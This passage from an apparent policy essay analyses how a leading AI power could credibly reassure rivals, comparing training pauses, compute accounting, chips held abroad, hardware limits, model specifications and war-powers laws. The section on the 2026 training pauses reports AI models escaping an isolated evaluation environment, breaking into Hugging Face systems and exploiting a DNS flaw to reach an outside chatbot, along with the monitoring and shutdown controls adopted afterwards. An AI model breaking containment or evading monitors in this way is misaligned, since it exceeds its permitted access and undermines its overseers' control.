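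The INF Treaty came close to this for one class of weapon, because inspectors could watch each side destroy its missiles. AI is a harder case because developers still cannot make their systems reliably refuse forbidden requests, and users have often found ways around the restrictions. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply remove much of its refusal training. A government might therefore undo the guarantee quickly and in secret, and its reversal time could easily be shorter than a rival's response time.

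A rival would also have to believe that no other powerful system existed. Checking the systems it knew about would be difficult enough, particularly if American developers wanted to protect their methods. Ruling out a secret system might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

Even a guarantee that worked perfectly on the AI could leave the rival exposed. Systems that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in materials or biology that people could turn into weapons. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research. AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee to the next. Patell and Guest warn that behaviour locked in so firmly would be hard to correct if the system turned out to be dangerous, and that a government could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

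Making domination slow and visible may be more realistic than making it impossible. A rival would then have time to respond, as it does when a neighbour puts its tanks into distant storage.

### Doubt makes reassurance easier

The model assumes that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest stress that real governments would be much less sure. Such an advantage may not be possible, the United States may not be the country to gain it, and it may not want to use the advantage against others.

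In the example, B waits if it puts the chance of domination at 10% or less. Suppose B sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would then get it, and a 40% chance that A would use it. The chance of domination is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%, so B does not attack even if A sends no signal.

If new technical results raised the first figure to 60%, the total would become 12% and B would prefer war. A could still prevent war by lowering B's estimate of the probability that A is expansionist from 40% to one in three. A gesture would be just strong enough if every security-seeking state would make it and three in four expansionist states would copy it. This is a low standard, but A cannot meet it if every expansionist state is patient and careful enough to copy the gesture.

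Doubt does not reduce the penalty needed to stop an expansionist state that has actually gained a decisive advantage. A small penalty may still be worthwhile, because governments differ in how much they want to dominate others. A penalty of 30 would stop those that valued domination at less than 30, which might be enough to bring B's estimate below the limit. This is a reason to combine several modest measures, as Patell and Guest recommend, even if none would be convincing alone.

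A temporary lead also helps, because the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. If a peaceful government had a 3% chance each year of being replaced by an expansionist one, the risk would be about 9% over three years and 26% over ten. If B would accept a risk of up to 10%, it could tolerate a three-year lead but not a ten-year one. But an expansionist government that expected to lose its lead would have more reason to use it quickly.

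### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Analysts disagree widely about whether fear of an American or Chinese lead would cause a war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed preserving a balance of AI capabilities, at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Patell and Guest do not give a probability of their own.

How dangerous it is to come second in AI depends largely on whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) collects several views on this, including Fearon's. He argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain too dangerous to invade, even if the attacker had far better AI. The defender could hide its weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's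 cities, so the attacker could never be confident of stopping all of them. If Fearon is right, coming second would be much less dangerous than the decisive-advantage scenario implies, and a preventive war would make little sense. But he expects states to expand or change their nuclear forces if AI threatens them, which would carry its own risks.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly believed a rival was about to become invincible. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, shares this worry and warns of pressure to strike first. Mueller nevertheless thinks deterrence could prevent many such attacks. He also suggests that China may prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them, or may doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company.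 The second possibility fits poorly with the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo, but military researchers and national leaders may disagree with each other.

Mueller's argument implies that a leading state can frighten its rivals just by exaggerating what AI will do for it. He advises the United States against this, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to make dramatic claims to attract investment. A government may therefore have to reassure rivals about capabilities that neither it nor the companies will ever have.

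Secrecy could make such fears worse. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, show that when a rival can see military investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid power shifts, so peace prevails. When a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to build up in secret and reveal its new strength only once it has it. Rivals know this and may strike on suspicion alone. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise thinks a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives could be more dangerous than its arrival. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer, but Brundage expects speed to make developers and governments careless. Debs and Monteiro's result supports openness but does not show that going faster would help.

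A rival also has options short of war. Mueller points out that it could use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination, and that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker that expects to stay hidden. In the earlier example, B went to war only if it put the chance of domination above 10%. Suppose B would lose only 1 by covertly attacking A's data centres, and the attack had an even chance of ending A's lead. The attack would be worth trying whenever B put the chance of domination above 2%. A country that had done enough to prevent a war might therefore still face sabotage.

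## Which choices in an AI program could persuade a rival

Governments and companies make many choices about AI that a rival might notice, such as where to build data centres, whether to pause training and what laws to pass. Most are harder to interpret than the withdrawal of a bridging unit, because the same chips can be used to plan an attack or to answer customers' questions. A rival can still ask whether it can observe each choice, whether the choice would hurt an expansionist state more than a security-seeking one, and how quickly the state could reverse it. It should also ask whether a company would have made the same choice for profit. Washington had a similar doubt about Gorbachev, who might have cut Soviet forces because his intentions were peaceful or because his country was short of money.

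### Applying the four kinds of cost to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in a study for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, first applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. The table pairs some of their examples with reasons an expansionist state might accept the same costs.

| Kind of cost | Examples for AI | Why an expansionist state might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied-hands | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
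| Sunk | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | It also wants AI that works |
| Installment | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | It could pay for years in return for a lasting lead |
| Reducible | More interpretable models, standards for AI investment | It also gains from understanding its own systems |

The study describes a costly signal as one that hurts the sender if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk or installment costs. Most of the study's examples would also burden honest and deceptive states about equally. Accounting for chips is the most promising exception, because a state with a secret program would have something to hide.

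### What data centres reveal

Large data centres are the most visible part of an AI program because their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Spending can also reveal growth. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

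A rival can learn from these figures how fast an American company is growing, but very little about what the United States wants. A company with enough customers would buy the same chips whether its government was peaceful or expansionist. A decision not to build is just as ambiguous, because the company may have run short of money, electricity or customers.

The size of a site is also a poor guide to what its owner trains there. Developers measure a training run by how many arithmetic operations it takes, and 10²⁶ has become a common threshold for regulation. Current chips can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilowatt of computing power. If training achieves 30% of that rate, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. A 20-megawatt site, which would attract much less attention, would need a little over six months.

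Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of these runs have usually been too high. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability.

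Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, can also fail to reflect important progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Differences in data and test settings make these comparisons rough, but a rival that watched only pretraining would have missed much of the change.

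This is a problem for agreements that rely on finding large training runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that computers too small for anyone to monitor may already be enough to train dangerous systems. A commenter points out in reply that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A country's total computing power therefore limits how many ideas its researchers can test, even if it reveals little about any single model.

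Size is most useful as an early warning. A new site on the scale of Colossus 2 usually takes a year or more to build, so a rival can see a large expansion coming. But a company can switch chips it already has from serving customers to research within days, and the building will look the same from above.

A rival can learn a little about a state's intent from where it puts its data centres. A state that puts its main computers deep underground or on a military base pays more to protect them from attack, which a commercial operator would seldom do. An ordinary site beside a city is easier to attack, but choosing one tells a rival less because companies choose such sites for convenience.

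### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

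The new safeguards did not prevent an agent in training from exploiting a flaw in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, and sending questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's revised safeguards in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

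A foreign government could not see either pause. It learned of the second from news reports on 26 September, six days after the pause began, including *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). To a rival, an unverified pause is only a declaration about posture. It is slightly more credible than cheap talk, because many employees would know if the company had lied and one of them might say so.

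The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But an expansionist state would also want to stop its models from escaping and breaking into other people's computers. It would accept the same expense, delays and computing demands for its own safety, so accepting them does not show that a state is peaceful.

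An expansionist state would also lose little by waiting 25 days. If it had a two-year lead, the pause would use up about 3% of it. The state could then resume training without building anything, whereas Gorbachev would have had to rebuild the missiles he destroyed.

Commercial motives explain part of the behaviour. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a coordinated pause with rival companies. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with that shortage has less to lose from a pause that also slows its competitors. But a shortage of computing power for customers does not explain why OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after two documented escapes.

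罗 (2026) drew a similar distinction in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the Beijing News. 罗 accepted that the incidents were real and the warnings sincere, but asked why the companies furthest ahead wanted everyone to slow down. 罗 also reported that Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, citing unfinished safety work. One newspaper commentary doesn't establish what Chinese leaders thought, but it shows that a reader in Beijing could believe in the danger and still distrust the people warning of it.

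On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. Anyone can see that a company has not released a model, but the company still has it. A delay therefore protects the public but may not reassure a foreign government, which also loses the chance to examine the model.

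### Caps on training

A lasting cap on the size of training runs could hold back an expansionist state more than a short pause would, but a fixed cap restricts developers less as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what now takes nine times as many.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators cover large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. At the lower threshold, the hypothetical 20-megawatt site could finish a run in about 19 days, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

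A developer can also shift its effort to whatever a cap leaves out, as Khrushchev did when he cut his infantry and invested in missiles. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan warned in reply that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic proposes to judge the finished models instead, along with their ability to evade monitoring and the amount of AI research they do. These measurements are closer to what a rival fears, but outsiders cannot make them without access to the laboratory.

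### A declaration without deadlines

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, which Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a response to the shared risks of advanced AI. The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains no deadline, no numerical limit on AI and no penalty for breaking a promise.

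Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decline. Their clearest commitment was to install mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. Nine days later, OpenAI described its 35-second control, which met much of that commitment. A company gives up little by promising something it has already decided to do. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA thought the agreement was too weak.

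An expansionist government could sign the Paris Call in its present form without changing anything. The call could still become useful if it leads to shared standards that outsiders can check, just as diplomacy often prepares for a treaty.

### Compute accounts that inspectors can check

Inspectors would learn more from how a company uses its chips than from how many it has, because a company that is slowing its AI development and one that is not could have identical buildings and electricity bills. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the hours of chip time and the kind of work, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing power to make AI more capable, while a company that is slowing down uses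 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

A limit of this kind suits a security-seeking state fairly well, because it preserves income from customers while slowing research somewhat. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if a company cuts research from 66% to 20% of its computing power and nothing else changes, progress falls to about 58% of its former rate. But if AI made its research staff 2.7 times as productive, progress would return to its former rate. A rival would therefore need to watch how much research AI systems do as well as how much computing power they use.

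The accounts would also have to be accurate. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is too easy to cheat, and that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all computing power, a company spending $10 billion a quarter could hide about $600 million of it, more than Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

AI companies have started to open their internal work to outside scrutiny, though not to inspection by foreign governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest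 and publication. Beijing might reasonably doubt that evaluators chosen by an American company would expose an American military program.

Letting a rival send its own inspectors would be more convincing. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that trust is worth 12 to a security-seeking state and 30 to an expansionist one, and that either state loses 8 in secrets by admitting inspectors. The security-seeking state gains 4 by admitting them. An expansionist state with a hidden program gains only if the inspectors miss it. If the only consequence of discovery were losing that trust, the inspectors would need at least a 73% chance of finding the program to deter the state from inviting them. If discovery also brought a penalty of 20, a 44% chance would be enough. These values are invented, but the example shows why even imperfect inspections can reveal something about a state's aims.

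Undeclared sites would remain the main gap. Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues (2025), write that even the technology for checking known systems is at an early stage, and they cite Harack and colleagues (2025) on the difficulty of proving that no secret systems exist. By Kaplan's figures, a secret program may need fewer chips than experts had assumed, which makes that proof harder still.

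A state could expel the inspectors in a day, but doing so would warn its rival. The state would then need time to build a dangerous new system with the chips it moved back to research. If that took six months and the rival needed two months to respond, the rival would have four months to spare. If the state already had such a system and only needed chips to run it, the rival might not have time to respond.

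### Chips held in another country

Patell and Guest also suggest placing some of a country's AI chips under another government's control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States used AI to threaten another country's survival. Harack and colleagues have discussed a similar idea for enforcing international agreements. The chips would serve as a deposit that the United States could use indefinitely without taking it back. If the host instead held a cash deposit that it had to return on a fixed date, an expansionist state could wait for that date.

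The arrangement would be worse for an expansionist state than for a peaceful one, because only the expansionist state would expect to lose its chips. It would also be fairly visible if the rival could visit the site. But the host must be willing to act, and a close American ally might refuse to destroy the chips. There is also a risk that a host friendly to China would seize them without cause. Companies build abroad to find cheaper power or new customers, so an ordinary foreign data centre is not a signal of restraint. A contract that gave the host the right to destroy the equipment would be much harder to explain as a business decision.

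The deposit would also have to grow. Suppose a country keeps 40% of its computing power abroad, then quadruples the total in a year, at about the rate Anthropic's spending has grown, and builds all the new capacity at home. The share abroad falls to 10%, which the country may be able to do without. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

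A state with a large lead might try to take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on another country, so the attacker would have to strike both places at once. The models might survive the loss of the chips, because their weights are data and the owner could keep a copy at home. Keeping chips abroad therefore limits how much AI a state can run without depriving it of the models it has already trained.

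### Limits built into hardware

A state could also restrict what its chips can do. Patell and Guest discuss *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, devices attached to AI chips that might prevent them from training or running systems with certain dangerous abilities. They cite an estimate by Petrie and colleagues that the technology could take several years to develop. A rival would also have to inspect the devices closely enough to be sure their makers had left no secret way around them.

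If such limits worked, they could distinguish a peaceful state from an expansionist one, much as the loss of a landing brigade does, because the peaceful state would keep most civilian uses of its chips while the expansionist state would lose some military ones. The distinction would be imperfect because general scientific research can also produce weapons. A state could escape the limits by making new chips without them, which would probably take months or years if it had to restart production. If it had a hidden stock of unrestricted chips, it could use those immediately.

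*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, would build a similar limit into weapons. Such a weapon would assess its surroundings and fire only in response to an attack, so its owner could not use it to strike first. Armed forces already lock nuclear weapons to stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, but the government can unlock them, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government itself. The shield's designers would also have to define an attack in terms that sensors could recognise and an enemy could not fake.

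### Testing, published rules and the law

Money spent on testing AI is poor evidence of peaceful aims, because an army that plans to attack also wants weapons it can control. Companies likewise want products that work. Patell and Guest make this point about research into keeping models within their rules, which developers and governments would pay for anyway. Spending could reveal much only if it exceeded what a self-interested developer would choose, and outsiders rarely know how much such a developer would spend.

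A *model specification* is a document that describes how a developer intends an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, echoing American commitments in the United Nations Charter. A rival could read the text and test the public model by asking it to help plan an invasion, but it could not test a private version the developer had supplied to the armed forces. The government could train the rule out of that version within days without changing the published document.

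Government procedures could make the rule somewhat harder to abandon. Patell and Guest suggest audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, limited access to the altered models and a public process for changing the specification. Each would create more witnesses, so a government that cheated would be more likely to be caught. Commercial motives still weaken the signal, since a company that sells abroad has reason to tell foreign customers that its product respects their sovereignty.

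An advantage of laws on military use is that they come from the state and have no obvious commercial explanation. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another country. This would deprive an expansionist president of surprise, while a president with no plan to attack would lose less. Patell and Guest note that Congress has considered several such bills but passed none.

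The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The rules on covert action also have gaps. A president must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress before such an action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can inform only eight senior members, or can explain afterward why no notice was given. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the vague requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline.

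Repealing a law usually takes months, but a president can get around one much faster. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, so the law's 60-day limit did not apply. A rival should therefore estimate how long it would take government lawyers to find an exception. New laws could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that a sudden change to the rules on AI weapons might convince other countries that the United States was about to acquire them.

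### When a company's choice is evidence about its government

A rival could learn something about OpenAI from its pauses. But if an expansionist American government would also have let the company pause, the rival learns nothing from the pauses about the government's intentions.

Suppose China puts the probability that the United States is security-seeking at 0.4, and an American company has an 80% chance of pausing if its government leaves it alone. If an expansionist government would stop half of these pauses, the chance of a pause under that government is 40%. A pause that China could verify would then raise its estimate to 0.57. An expansionist government would have little reason to prevent a pause of two weeks, but might well prevent one of two years. A company's restraint is therefore better evidence about its government when it lasts long enough to damage the country's military position.

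CSET notes that AI companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries, and that signals are more credible when companies and officials give compatible messages. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* distinguishes between commercial, national and human perspectives on AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but the United States government did not, so a rival could not treat the companies' promises as American policy.

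Governments can also obtain what companies build. Patell and Guest point to American defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. If the government could buy an unrestricted model from one company, another company's restraint would make little difference to a rival. The more the government relies on a single developer, the more that developer's limits matter, but the more reason the government has to override them.

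A government can adopt a company's restraint as its own by turning it into law, paying to verify it or refusing to buy from firms that reject it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for such government action to support an agreed slowdown. A rival would learn more from that action than from the company's request, because the government would be limiting its own choices.

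### How the choices compare

The table grades each choice as evidence that a state has peaceful aims, assuming careful design but only the technology available in late 2026. None is strong evidence, partly because a state that expects a large lead has much to gain from being trusted.

Open accounts and chips abroad rank highest because an expansionist state has more to fear from them than other states do, and because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Inspectors could tell a rival how much computing power remains at home, and so whether the deposit abroad is still large enough to matter. A secret program would weaken both measures. Hardware limits could eventually rank higher, but a rival cannot rely on unfinished devices. Legal limits rank above model specifications because the state itself adopts them and takes longer to repeal them. The grade for data centres rests mainly on the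 warning they give, and pauses would move up a grade if they lasted for years and outsiders could check them.

| Choice | Can a rival see it? | Does it cost an expansionist state more? | How fast can the state undo it? | Could business explain it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounts open to a rival's inspectors | Yes, except for secret sites | Yes, if it has a program to hide | Days, but with a clear warning | Hardly | Moderate |
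| Chips under another country's control | Yes, if the host allows visits | Yes, if the deposit is large and the host will act | Months or more to replace them | Partly | Moderate |
| Legal limits on military use | The law, but not secret operations | Somewhat, through lost surprise | Months to repeal, days to evade | No | Weak |
| Hardware limits on use | Only with close inspection | Yes, if they work | Months or years, unless it has hidden chips | Hardly | Weak for now |
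| Restraint in data centre size and siting | Yes, for large sites | Slightly | A year or more to build | Yes | Weak |
| Pause or cap on training | Not without inspection | Slightly, if it is short | Hours or days | Partly | Very weak |
| Published model specifications | The text, but not private models | Hardly | Days | Yes | Very weak |
| Spending on testing | Partly | No | At the next budget | Yes | Very weak |
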